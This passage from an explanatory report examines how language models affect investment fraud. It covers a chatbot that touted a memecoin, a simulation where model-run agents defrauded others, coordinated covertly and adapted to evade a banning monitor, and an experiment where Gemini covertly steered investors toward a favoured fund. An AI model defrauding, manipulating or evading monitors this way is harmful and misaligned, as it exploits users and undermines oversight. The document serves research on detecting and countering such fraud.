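On 10 October, someone other than the bot launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), the coin that made the bot famous, through the platform Pump.fun. That person tagged the bot's account, which then endorsed the coin. Ayrey explained this a few days later, when ForkLog reported rumours that the bot had created GOAT itself.

The model's part was promotion. One post to followers read, "i'm going to use this power to make you all rich", according to CoinDesk (2024). But Ayrey had said in July that he approved the posts before they appeared. If he was still doing so in October, he could have stopped the endorsements.

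GOAT's price rose nearly 2,000% in two days, bringing its market value to $150 million. Its market value later reached almost $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* By then, the bot's wallet contained more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency, much of it from people who hoped the bot would promote their coins too.

The price then halved in a day after a typo in a post led people to suspect that a human was writing the account's posts (Hoang, 2024, *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*). It partly recovered once Ayrey blamed the model for the error. On 25 October, The Block reported another fall of nearly 17% in 24 hours (*AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*, 2024).

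Ayrey owned 1.25 million GOAT, and people had sent the coin to the bot's wallet. The posts therefore count as touting in the broad sense, but that alone does not make the episode a pump-and-dump.

The case is also weak evidence that AI writes unusually persuasive promotions. If the price halved because people suspected a human author, buyers were paying partly for the novelty of a coin that an AI had endorsed. A promoter who secretly used a language model would not benefit from that novelty.

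### Are memecoins securities in the United States?

US regulators generally do not treat memecoins as securities, so most memecoin promotion falls outside the rules for stock promoters. The SEC's February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* applies a test from the 1946 Supreme Court case *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Under this test, a sale is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest in an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. SEC staff argue that memecoin promoters don't pool buyers' money to build anything, and that any profits come from speculation and market sentiment.

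According to the statement, promoters who mainly hype a coin on social media and get it listed on trading platforms probably aren't making the kind of effort the test requires. Oddly, this makes a promoter who offers only hype less likely to fall under securities law than one who promises to build a business.

The staff statement had no legal force, and it excluded products that use the memecoin label to evade the law. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that the statement also left open who would oversee memecoins. On 17 March 2026 the Commission itself issued an interpretation, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) joined, according to Chapman's *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026).

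DLA Piper's *SEC and CFTC issue interpretive release on crypto* (2026) explains that the interpretation classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", which are not securities. Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, two coins that began as jokes, are listed separately as "digital commodities", which aren't securities either. However, the Howey test remains binding, according to Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026). A seller who raises money for a memecoin by promising to build a profitable business around it could still be selling an investment contract.

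SEC staff note that other federal and state agencies may still prosecute memecoin fraud under other laws. The CFTC has indicated that some non-security crypto assets could count as commodities under the Commodity Exchange Act, according to Olshan's *SEC Issues Helpful Guidance Regarding Treatment of Crypto Assets* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission told USC Viterbi in 2022 that it can investigate deceptive claims about cryptocurrency investments.

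## What do language models add to a promotion campaign?

Promoters automated stock touting long before language models, mostly through email. *Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) cites industry estimates that over 80% of email was spam and that 15% of spam touted stocks. Touting suited spammers because recipients bought the shares through their own brokers, so no payment led back to the sender. Sending the emails cost very little because spammers used other people's virus-infected home computers.

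### What stock spam did to volume and price

Frieder and Zittrain collected emails that touted more than 500 small stocks between January 2004 and July 2005. They matched the emails with trading data from Pink Sheets, an over-the-counter market with no listing standards, and compared the touted stocks with randomly chosen ones that nobody had touted. The most actively traded stock in the sample came from the touted group 4% of the time on days without touting emails and 70% of the time on days with them.

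Prices moved much less than volume. In the more heavily touted half of the campaigns, a spammer who bought the day before the emails started and sold on the day the emails peaked would have made 4.29% on average, before trading costs. Someone who bought at the close on the peak day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost 5.37%. These trades are hypothetical, since Frieder and Zittrain couldn't see who bought and sold. Some of the loss may be an ordinary reversal, if spammers picked stocks that were already rising, but probably not all of it, because the touted stocks did worse afterwards than NASDAQ stocks that had risen by a similar amount.

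Böhme and Holz (2006), in *The Effect of Stock Spam on Financial Markets*, studied 111 stocks and also found that spam affected both trading volume and price. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a price change that the stock's normal behaviour doesn't explain. According to *Does pump and dump spam work?* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2006), these averaged +1.7% on the day of the spam, then −0.9%, +0.9%, −1.1% and −0.9% on the next four days, which erased the gain.

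These price rises are far smaller than the triple-digit ones in the SEC cases that Aggarwal and Wu studied. One likely reason is that the spam studies include campaigns that failed, whereas the SEC tends to pursue schemes that worked.

Stock spam later declined sharply. In March 2007 the SEC suspended trading in 35 touted stocks for at least ten trading days. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, analysed about 41,000 touting emails and found that the daily average fell from 51 before the suspensions to fewer than 8 afterwards. Campaigns had raised trading volume by 260%, but after the suspensions they had no significant effect on it. The emails came from a single collector's archive, so some of the decline could reflect changes in what reached that archive. Still, unlike a spam filter, a suspension hurts spammers by leaving them with shares that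 nobody can trade.

About 60% of the emails disclosed a conflict of interest, such as payment from someone who planned to sell. Hu and colleagues found that those emails still moved the market, but less than the others did.

Automated touting then spread to social media. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) examined nine million tweets about US stocks and found coordinated groups of bots that mentioned obscure stocks alongside popular ones, apparently to reach the popular stocks' audience. Promoters could therefore produce touts in bulk before language models arrived.

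### When a campaign pays

A simple formula gives a promoter's expected profit:

Profit = N(r·v·m − c) − F

N is the number of people the promoter contacts, and r is the share of them who invest. Those who invest put in v on average, and the promoter keeps a fraction m of that money as profit. Each contact costs c. F is the total of the costs that don't depend on N, such as setting up accounts.

An average contact brings in r·v·m, so it pays for itself only if r·v·m is greater than c. The break-even response rate is therefore c/(v·m). Covering the fixed costs as well requires a response rate of at least (c + F/N)/(v·m).

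The value of m depends on the type of fraud. A fake trading platform can keep nearly everything its victims deposit, so m is close to 1. In the earlier stock pump example, followers paid the group $3.5 million for shares that had cost it $1.2 million, so m was about 0.66.

Email campaigns earned very little per message. The most heavily touted stock in Frieder and Zittrain's sample, China World Trade Corp., had $36,842 of trading on its busiest touting day. Frieder and Zittrain guess that such a campaign involves 10 million emails and that the average buyer invests $100, which implies about 36 buyers per million emails. If all that trading was followers buying from the spammer, and the spammer made the average 4.29% return, the day's profit was about $1,500, or $150 per million emails.

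This estimate is rough, but it shows why spammers needed to send messages almost for free. It also shows that a language model could save them little on writing, because one text went to millions of recipients and the cost of writing it was already close to zero per recipient.

Personal messages are more expensive. Suppose a promoter pays 50 cents per contact for someone to look up and write to 100,000 people. One in 1,000 invests $2,000, the promoter keeps half, and fixed costs are $20,000. The table shows what happens if AI either cuts the cost per contact by 90% or doubles the response rate. All the numbers are invented.

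| Campaign | Cost per contact | Response rate | Profit | Break-even response rate, before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI lowers the cost | $0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | $75,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI raises the response rate | $0.50 | 2 in 1,000 | $130,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Making the messages free would add at most $50,000 to the original profit, because that is all the campaign spent on them. Doubling the response rate would add $100,000, but only experiments on people can show whether messages written by a model would double it.

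Lower costs make the biggest difference to campaigns that would otherwise lose money. If a campaign contacted 100,000 people and only 30 invested, it would lose $40,000 at 50 cents per contact but make $5,000 at 5 cents. Cheaper messages could therefore attract new promoters and let existing ones target people who were previously unprofitable to contact.

The formula treats investors as independent, which suits a fake platform better than a pump-and-dump, where the promoter needs enough followers to sell to without pushing the price back down. A higher response rate can therefore raise m as well as r, and a small campaign may earn nothing.

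### Why cheap conversation may matter more than cheap text

The email spammers never had to talk to anyone, but people who run investment-club scams may have to chat with their targets for weeks. Most of that time is wasted if most targets never pay. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) used this problem to explain why some fraudsters tell absurd stories.

Herley compares a fraudster to a detection system that tries to pick out the people who will pay. A false positive is someone the fraudster pursues without getting any money. A far-fetched story about West African riches leads most readers to delete the email, which helps the fraudster because the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more victims, but also many more people who ask questions for a week and then drop out.

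Language models can give fraudsters a reason to use more believable pitches by making conversations cheaper. Suppose a believable pitch attracts 1,000 replies and 10 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each, while an absurd pitch attracts 50 replies and 5 people pay the same amount. If each conversation takes $20 of a worker's time, the believable pitch loses $10,000 and the absurd one makes $4,000. If a language model can hold each conversation for $1, the believable pitch makes $9,000 and the absurd one makes $4,950.

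This extends Herley's argument, which predates chatbots, and it assumes the model converses as well as the worker did. If the extended argument holds, investors should see fewer of the ridiculous offers that are easy to recognise as scams. Fraudsters could also find it worthwhile to pursue people who are more sceptical.

By making conversations cheap, language models could greatly increase the number of victims. In Herley's analysis, when potential victims become ten times rarer in a population, the number a fraudster can profitably find may fall a thousandfold. Fraudsters also need to find many victims to learn how to recognise one, which is difficult when potential victims are rare. Cheap conversations would make that learning less expensive.

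The argument is weaker for a public stock pump. A forum post takes the promoter the same effort no matter how many readers ignore it, and the readers it convinces buy the shares without talking to the promoter. Reducing the work of conversation matters most for schemes that recruit buyers or depositors one at a time.

### What a promoter still needs

In the earlier stock example, the group spent far more on buying shares before the pump than on promotion, and a language model doesn't supply the money for those shares. If AI had halved the group's promotion bill, its profit would have risen only from $2.0 million to $2.15 million.

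The promoter also needs accounts and an audience. Social media companies can ban accounts, and a new account has no followers. The promoter can buy reach through advertising, but using a model to write an advertisement doesn't make it cheaper to show to people. Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT moved the market because many people already followed the bot.

Finally, a promoter needs an asset to sell. In a stock pump, the promoter has to find a company with a small float and acquire its shares, and a regulator can suspend trading in them. This step is much easier in cryptocurrency, where a promoter can launch a new memecoin in minutes. Cheaper promotion is therefore likely to make more difference there than in the stock market.

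### What happened when AI agents ran the frauds

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models behave when they control many accounts. The test took place on a simulated social network of 110 agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do. Ten malicious agents had instructions to get as many others as possible to send them money. The other 100 played ordinary users with varied ages and personalities. Agents could post, comment and send private messages, and the ordinary ones could also transfer money.

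The frauds came from a standard classification of 28 types, including fake lotteries, romance scams and bogus charities. Only three of the 28 were investment frauds. Ren and colleagues measured success by the share of private conversations with malicious agents that ended in fraud and the share of the 100 ordinary agents that were victims by the end. The table gives results for some of the models they used to run the malicious agents.

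| Model behind the malicious agents | Conversations ending in fraud | Ordinary agents defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

Small differences in the table may not mean much, because elsewhere the study gives two figures, 12% and 15%, for the share of ordinary agents that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded in what appear to be the same conditions.

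Claude 4 Sonnet was the most successful in conversation, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many agents. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to DeepSeek-R1's public activity. Its agents wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o, and the comments kept bringing fraudulent posts back into other users' feeds. But Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 and defrauded only 2% of the ordinary agents, so producing more text was not enough by itself.

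The DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents when they could share information and plans in private, and 17% when they could not. Without the private channel, their success rate in conversation also fell from 60.2% to 35%. When they had the channel, a lead agent sometimes assigned roles to the others, such as a relative or an official who would vouch for the story. Human gangs can also assign roles this way, but they have to pay their members and trust them.

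Longer conversations were also more successful. When the limit on chats was raised from 5 rounds to 40, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8% to 60.2% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 10.2% to 76.5%. If people respond in a similar way, the conversations most likely to succeed are also the ones that take a human fraudster the most time.

The models rarely refused to take part, even though their instructions plainly described a fraud. Llama 3.1 405B often took no action. Among the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, at 0.3% of the time.

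These percentages don't estimate how many people would fall for such a fraud, because the victims were language models too. The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-32B for the ordinary agents. When Ren and colleagues replaced it with the stronger DeepSeek-V3, malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 1% of the ordinary agents instead of 11%, and none of their private conversations succeeded. The simulation also had no market. Victims sent money directly to the fraudsters, so the results are more relevant to fake platforms than to pump-and-dumps.

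All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. More capable models generally defrauded more agents in the simulation, but o4-mini, which had the highest capability score, defrauded only 6%. Newer models may also refuse more often, or be harder to fool when they play the victims. The comparison between coordinated and isolated agents is more informative than any single success rate, although Ren and colleagues ran it on only one model.

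### Which countermeasures worked in the simulation

Ren and colleagues first added warnings to fraudulent posts and private chats halfway through each run. The share of agents that DeepSeek-V3 defrauded fell from 15% to 10%, but its success rate in private conversations rose from 45.8% to 50%. Ren and colleagues think the rate rose because the malicious agents adapted to the warnings. The rise could also be chance, since it is small and the same warnings reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 52.9% to 46.2%.

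Banning accounts worked better. A separate model acted as a monitor, reading each agent's public posts and comments, giving the agent a risk score and banning those above a threshold. With the monitor in place, the share of agents defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 15% to 3%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the malicious agents and banned no ordinary ones. In a further test, the surviving malicious agents studied the behaviour of banned agents and changed their own, and the share caught fell from about 90% to 75%.

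A third measure was to instruct the ordinary agents to warn others when they noticed a fraud or fell for one. When all of them took part, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 2% instead of 15%, and the result was almost as good when only half did. Real victims may be too embarrassed to warn strangers, and an investment-club scam can surround them with fake members who contradict any warning.

### Can anyone detect a coordinated promotion?

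Many detectors look for accounts that post nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. Cyabra, which sells such software, reports in *The Fake Networks Manipulating Stock Market Conversations* that fake accounts made up 13% of the conversation about ten stocks on X in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Cyabra puts its accuracy at over 90%. But a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine accounts would report a 10% share even if there were no fakes, so the true shares could be much lower. The figures also don't show how much of the text came from AI, because they only measure fake accounts.

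*AIMM* (Neela, 2025) describes a prototype that gives each stock a daily manipulation risk score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum of five signals: the number of Reddit posts about the stock, how positive they are, how many come from accounts that behave like bots, how similar the posts are to one another, and whether the stock's price or trading volume is unusual. The similarity score is the share of pairs that nearly match among all pairs of posts in a sample of up to 200. If three of four posts are copies of the same message, three of the six pairs match, and the similarity score is 50%.

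Neela tested the system on 33 days of trading in individual stocks. Three were days of supposed manipulation, one each for GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry during the meme-stock rallies of 2021, and the other 30 were normal. At the default alert threshold of 0.5, the system raised no alerts. It still ranked the days well, scoring the manipulation day higher in about 89 of the 90 possible pairings with a normal day. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 caught all three manipulation days with no false alarms, a result Neela calls suspiciously good.

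Several problems weaken this result. Reddit's data for 2021 were no longer available, so Neela generated artificial data to match published descriptions of the rallies. The test partly shows, then, that the system can find patterns its developer put there. Neela also chose the system's weights with the GameStop rally in mind. In a separate test on GameStop, a simple rule using only price and volume distinguished manipulation days from normal ones better than the full system did.

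Neela argues that the system's advantage is early warning, but the evidence for that is inconsistent. In one passage, GameStop's score exceeds 0.55 on four days in January 2021, the first of them 22 days before the peak, but in another the score never goes above 0.45 that month.

Thirty normal days are also far too few to measure the false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10% a day. A regulator monitoring 5,000 stocks might have to investigate about 500 false alarms every day. All three positive cases were widely discussed stocks on a major exchange, so the test reveals little about the tiny companies that pump-and-dump groups usually choose.

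Language models make this kind of detection harder because a promoter can use them to generate hundreds of differently worded versions of the same message. Neela lists paraphrasing as one way to evade the system. Other clues are harder to remove by rewriting, such as accounts that appeared in the same week, posts made within minutes of one another, and unusual trading before the promotion. The system cannot monitor private channels, where most of the persuasion in an investment-club scam takes place.

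## How much online investment writing is AI-generated, and what follows it in the market?

By late 2023, AI wrote at least part of about one in seven articles on Seeking Alpha, a subscription website for stock analysis. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for memes and risky bets, the share reached about 7% of longer posts by the end of 2024. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* by running articles and posts through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. Their sample covers June 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, to December 2024.

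A team of more than 60 editors at Seeking Alpha reviews every article before publication, and authors must disclose any shares they own in the companies they cover. WallStreetBets users can post instantly, under as many aliases as they like, and earn only upvotes. The main sample consists of 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments, each focused on one company.

The AI-generated share of writing on Seeking Alpha peaked at 13.7% and fell to about 3% by the end of 2024, after the site banned AI-written articles. Some authors probably stopped using AI, but others may have learned to disguise it. On WallStreetBets, the share was under 2% until mid-2023 and then climbed steadily to 7.1%. The data stop two years ago, so current shares could be much higher. The data also don't cover X, StockTwits or Telegram.

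A separate study of about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles by Bradshaw, Ma and colleagues found a nearly identical peak of 13.5%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*. Both teams used GPTZero, so the two estimates aren't fully independent, although Bradshaw's team also used a second detector.

### How reliable is the detector?

GPTZero gives each text three probabilities: that AI wrote all of it, that a person and AI wrote it together, and that a person wrote all of it. Hirshleifer and colleagues add the first two to get the AI probability. An article with probabilities of 58%, 2% and 40% has an AI probability of 60%.

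The 13.7% peak is described as an average AI probability, but it is more likely the share of articles that GPTZero classified as AI-written or mixed. The average AI probability on Seeking Alpha was 10.65% over the two years after ChatGPT's release, which is too high for a series that peaked at 13.7% and stayed near 3% for most of 2024.

To test GPTZero on financial writing, Hirshleifer and colleagues collected 1,000 Seeking Alpha articles and 1,000 WallStreetBets messages from 2020 and 2021, when people almost certainly wrote all of them. They also had three language models rewrite 2,854 *Wall Street Journal* articles in the style of each forum, which produced 17,124 AI-written texts. GPTZero classified 98% of the collection correctly, compared with 81% for the next best detector.

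The 98% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because AI wrote 90% of the texts. A detector that labelled every text as AI would have scored 90%, higher than any of GPTZero's rivals. The figure also doesn't show how often GPTZero labels human writing as AI. If all its errors were of that kind, it mislabelled about 19% of the human texts.

Better evidence comes from the months before ChatGPT, when GPTZero flagged almost nothing on either forum. Hirshleifer and colleagues also cite Jabarian and Imas's test on general writing, in which GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts of medium length or longer and missed at most 5% of AI-written ones.

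Even a 1% false positive rate matters when AI-written texts are rare. If AI wrote 30 of 1,000 posts, GPTZero would catch 28 or 29 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 970, so people would have written about a quarter of the flagged posts.

Detection errors are more likely on short or edited text. Hirshleifer and colleagues kept only messages of more than 50 words, which excluded over 90% of WallStreetBets' posts and comments, and the median remaining message was 79 words long. The AI-written texts in their test were roughly 200 words long and unedited. The detector might classify a chatbot's draft as human-written after someone rewrites half of it. In that case, the true share of AI-assisted writing is higher than the estimates.

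GPTZero may also mistake hype for AI writing. In December 2024, a WallStreetBets user who owned 2,000 Intel shares announced a plan to buy 3,000 more with borrowed money and called the stock a "straight-up steal". GPTZero classified the post as AI-written with 99.98% confidence. Its listed reasons included a promotional tone and a speculative focus, but people write that way too. If GPTZero tends to flag excitable human posts, some of the market movements that seem to follow AI-written posts are following excitement instead.

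### When do writers use AI?

On Seeking Alpha, the AI probability was 22% higher for articles about a company that the author hadn't covered in the previous six months. It was also higher for companies with little news or few professional analysts. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared each author's articles only with that author's other articles, the 22% shrank to about 5%, so most of the difference reflects which authors use AI rather than when they use it.

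On WallStreetBets, the AI probability of posts varied with recent buying of a stock but not with unfamiliarity. Hirshleifer and colleagues measured how many more shares of each stock retail investors bought than sold over three days, relative to all retail trading in the stock. When a stock ranked in the top 10% on this measure, the AI probability of posts about it the next day was 5.2–5.6%, which is 44–55% above the average of 3.6%. The effect was much larger among posts that start a discussion, where the AI probability more than doubled from an average of 12.5%.

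This timing is equally consistent with a promoter who wants to exploit a rising stock and an enthusiast who has just bought it and wants to tell everyone why.

### What happens to trading and prices afterwards?

Hirshleifer and colleagues next looked at the five trading days after an AI-written text about a stock appeared, adjusting for company size, recent news, earnings announcements, the previous month's price movements and other factors.

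| Outcome over the next five trading days | After AI-written posts on WallStreetBets | After AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | About 5% higher | No clear change |
| Volatility | About 10% higher (weak evidence) | No clear change |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | No clear change | About 5% narrower |
| Odds of a 21-day high | 18% higher | No clear change |
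| Odds of a lottery-like event | 44% higher | 29% lower (weak evidence) |

A 21-day high means the stock's daily return, rather than its price, is the highest in 21 trading days. It counts as a lottery-like event if the stock's best return over those 21 days also ranks in the top tenth of all stocks.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a stock would otherwise have a 5% chance of a lottery-like event in a given week, 44% higher odds would raise that chance to about 7%.

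The estimates for WallStreetBets are imprecise because GPTZero found AI-written posts on only about 1,200 stock-days (a stock-day is one stock on one day). Judging by the study's margin of error, the increase in the odds of a lottery-like event could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to just over 100%.

Hirshleifer and colleagues scored the tone of each Seeking Alpha article from its positive and negative words, then measured how much the stock outperformed the market over the next five trading days. They summarise the main result as a return of 35 basis points, or 0.35%, in the week after highly bullish AI articles.

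That summary is easy to misread, because the 0.35% compares how returns varied with tone in AI and human articles. An increase of one standard deviation in positive tone was associated with a return 0.15 percentage points lower for human articles and 0.20 points higher for fully AI-written ones. But among articles with an average tone, returns were about 0.33 points lower after AI articles than after human ones, although the evidence for that difference is weak. By these estimates, buying after a bullish AI article would have earned about the same return as buying after an equally bullish human one.

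The result also depends on the version of the study. An earlier draft, Peng, Wang and colleagues' *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), found that AI content did not predict future returns on either forum. The WallStreetBets result was more stable. The increase in the odds of a lottery-like event was 32% in the draft and 44% in the version from five months later.

Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that AI articles on Seeking Alpha were less informative than human ones. Between the ten minutes before publication and the ten minutes after, trading volume rose 15.6% for human articles but only 8.0% for AI articles, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. This could fit with Hirshleifer and colleagues' result if investors underreact to AI articles at first and prices adjust over the following week. It is harder to reconcile with the earlier draft, in which prices responded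 more strongly to an article's tone on days with AI content.

AI may still have helped readers by widening coverage. Authors who adopted it published 33% more articles than those who didn't, and the share of companies that Seeking Alpha covered rose from about 40% to 47%. Many of the newly covered companies were small and neglected, and their shares became easier to trade. Promoters also favour small companies, so readers have more reason to check who wrote the analysis.

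### Do AI-written posts cause the price swings?

A surge of retail buying makes AI-written posts more common on WallStreetBets, and it could also raise trading and volatility by itself. Hirshleifer and colleagues adjusted for the previous month's returns and volatility, but not for the three days of retail buying that they found preceded AI use. One burst of enthusiasm could therefore produce the buying, the posts and the price jump. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within a single day, because WallStreetBets posts appear instantly and may be reactions to price movements.

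Hirshleifer and colleagues found no statistically significant link between human-written posts and lottery-like events. But they estimated that these posts were associated with about 15% higher odds of such events, and the margins of error are wide enough that AI and human posts may not differ.

The comments give more direct evidence that AI affects readers. On WallStreetBets, the tone of a text predicted the tone of later comments more than twice as strongly if AI wrote the text. Seeking Alpha showed no such difference. Hirshleifer and colleagues also link AI-assisted content on WallStreetBets to emotional language in the 2026 version of the study. AI may help people write posts whose tone spreads more easily, or people may use it mostly for stocks that are already popular on the forum.

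None of these data show an intent to manipulate prices. Hirshleifer and colleagues could see the posts but not the prompts, the writers' trades or any payments. The Intel post counts as touting in the broad sense, but its author disclosed the shares.

The sample is also poorly suited to finding pump-and-dumps. WallStreetBets bans posts about penny stocks and cryptocurrencies, and the median company in the forum's data was worth about $3 billion, compared with €11 million for the median target in the German pump-and-dump study. Hirshleifer and colleagues did not measure whether prices fell back after the lottery-like events or how much anyone lost.

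### Does editing make the difference?

Hirshleifer and colleagues argue that the effect of AI depends on the forum's rules, incentives and users. On Seeking Alpha, editors filter articles and authors have reputations to protect, so AI should mostly help people produce analysis. On WallStreetBets, nobody checks a post before it appears, so AI can just as easily help people produce hype.

This explanation is plausible, but comparing two forums can't isolate the effect of editing. Seeking Alpha's average retail user is 46 and reports a household income of $321,000. In a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users, 72% were under 29 and nearly half earned less than $50,000. Texts average 1,454 words on Seeking Alpha and 114 on WallStreetBets. Any of these differences could matter more than editing.

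The forums also differ when AI isn't involved. Human-written articles on Seeking Alpha preceded a 31% fall in the odds of a lottery-like event, about the same as the estimate for AI-written articles. Seeking Alpha's ban on AI-written articles is better evidence that rules matter, since these articles became much rarer after it. But too few remained to show whether stricter rules changed their effect on the market.

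Paid fake articles got past Seeking Alpha's editors before language models existed. Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019), in *Fake News*, studied 171 articles by 20 authors about 47 companies, drawn from an SEC investigation that followed undercover work by a whistleblower, Rick Pearson. Many were part of pump-and-dump schemes. Another study of the same crackdown, *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, found that Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to detect fakes and found no evidence that commenters had any.

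These human-written fakes provide a baseline for the effects of deliberate promotion. Kogan and colleagues found that trading volume rose over 50% more in the three days after a fake article than after other articles on the same platform. The effect was concentrated in very small companies. Among companies no larger than the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange, share prices rose 8% on average over six months. Within a year, they had fallen to 2.5% below where they started.

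The 5% rise in volume after AI-written posts on WallStreetBets isn't directly comparable with the larger figure from Kogan and colleagues, who compared fake articles with genuine ones. The companies that paid for fakes were also much smaller. Small companies were more likely to issue press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the fake articles, and some insiders positioned themselves to profit from the price rise.

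Timing may also have helped the fake articles. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) studied 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha and found that fake-news writers publish more in the days before a company reports its earnings. Uncertainty and attention are high then, and prices may soon move anyway, so it is hard to measure any article's effect, whether a person or a model wrote it.

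An AI detector can't identify fakes of this kind, because it estimates whether AI wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Kogan and colleagues used software that looks for linguistic signs of deception. When they set it to make few errors, it couldn't confidently classify most articles.

Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner found in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023) that after the SEC announced its findings about fake articles, retail investors traded less on all news from these platforms, including legitimate news. Trading volume in small companies fell by 23.5%. Widespread suspicion of AI-written promotion could have a similar effect, especially for small companies that few people write about.

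## Can a conversation with an AI change how people invest?

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message, which trading records and forum posts can't, by giving randomly chosen people different messages. Akbulut and colleagues did this in the finance part of their Google DeepMind study, which tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India.

### Two funds and a hidden goal

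The researchers recruited participants from online work platforms and told them they were trying out an AI investment service. Each participant divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two invented funds, aiming to make the most profit over five years. The stable fund tracked the world's 500 largest companies and might gain about 8% in a good year or lose about 2% in a bad one. The risky fund bought young companies in fields such as robotics and space exploration, and might gain or lose 25% or more.

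Participants then saw material that favoured one of the funds. A third of them read six cards, with three arguments for the favoured fund and three against the other. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, unaware that it had instructions to get them to move their money into the favoured fund. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other half, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

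Afterwards, participants divided the $1,000 again. They also received $1, which they could keep or stake on the split they had just chosen. They believed that a replay of past market data would double the stake, return it or halve it.

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of that outcome with the odds in the card group.

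| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of their money to the favoured fund | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Strengthened an existing preference for the favoured fund | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Asked to talk to a professional adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |

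The first row covers people who initially preferred the other fund. The second covers everyone else and counts those who moved at least half of their remaining money into the favoured fund. Both AI groups did significantly better than the cards on the first three outcomes, but not on requests for an adviser. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference only in strengthening existing preferences.

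In the experiment, a slanted conversation led more people to switch funds than slanted cards did. Every group saw slanted material, so the experiment can't show how many people would have switched after reading something balanced, or nothing at all. People who had the conversation also had more to read and got answers to their questions, and a human promoter might have done just as well.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as more effective in finance than in the study's other two subjects, public policy and health, but their results support this more clearly for reversed preferences than for strengthened ones. When told to manipulate, the AI reversed 65% of preferences in finance, compared with 55% in health and about 49% in public policy. The large odds ratios for strengthened preferences in finance are due largely to weak comparison cards, which strengthened only 17% of preferences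 there, compared with 47% in policy. The AI itself strengthened fewer preferences in finance than in policy.

### Why a ban on false statements would miss much of this

The AI instructed not to deceive was nearly as persuasive as the one instructed to manipulate. A model can favour a fund using only true statements, for example by mentioning that some small companies grow into giants but omitting how many go bankrupt. Covering such a conversation would require a rule about one-sided advice or concealed interests, because a rule aimed only at false statements would not apply.

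This conclusion needs some caution, because a model told not to deceive may still have done so. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the public policy conversations, where 8.8% of replies contained at least one tactic when the model had no instruction to use any, compared with 30.3% when it did. The finance conversations may have had different rates.

Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the AI more successful. In the policy conversations, the AI instructed to manipulate used these tactics in more than three times as many replies as the AI without those instructions, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while casting doubt on people or institutions around the user was associated with more. These are only correlations. Another AI model counted the tactics, with about 95% accuracy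 on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

Most participants don't seem to have noticed the hidden goal, so they probably saw little reason to discount the advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the finance conversations gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was the same whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate.

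### Did anyone make a bad investment?

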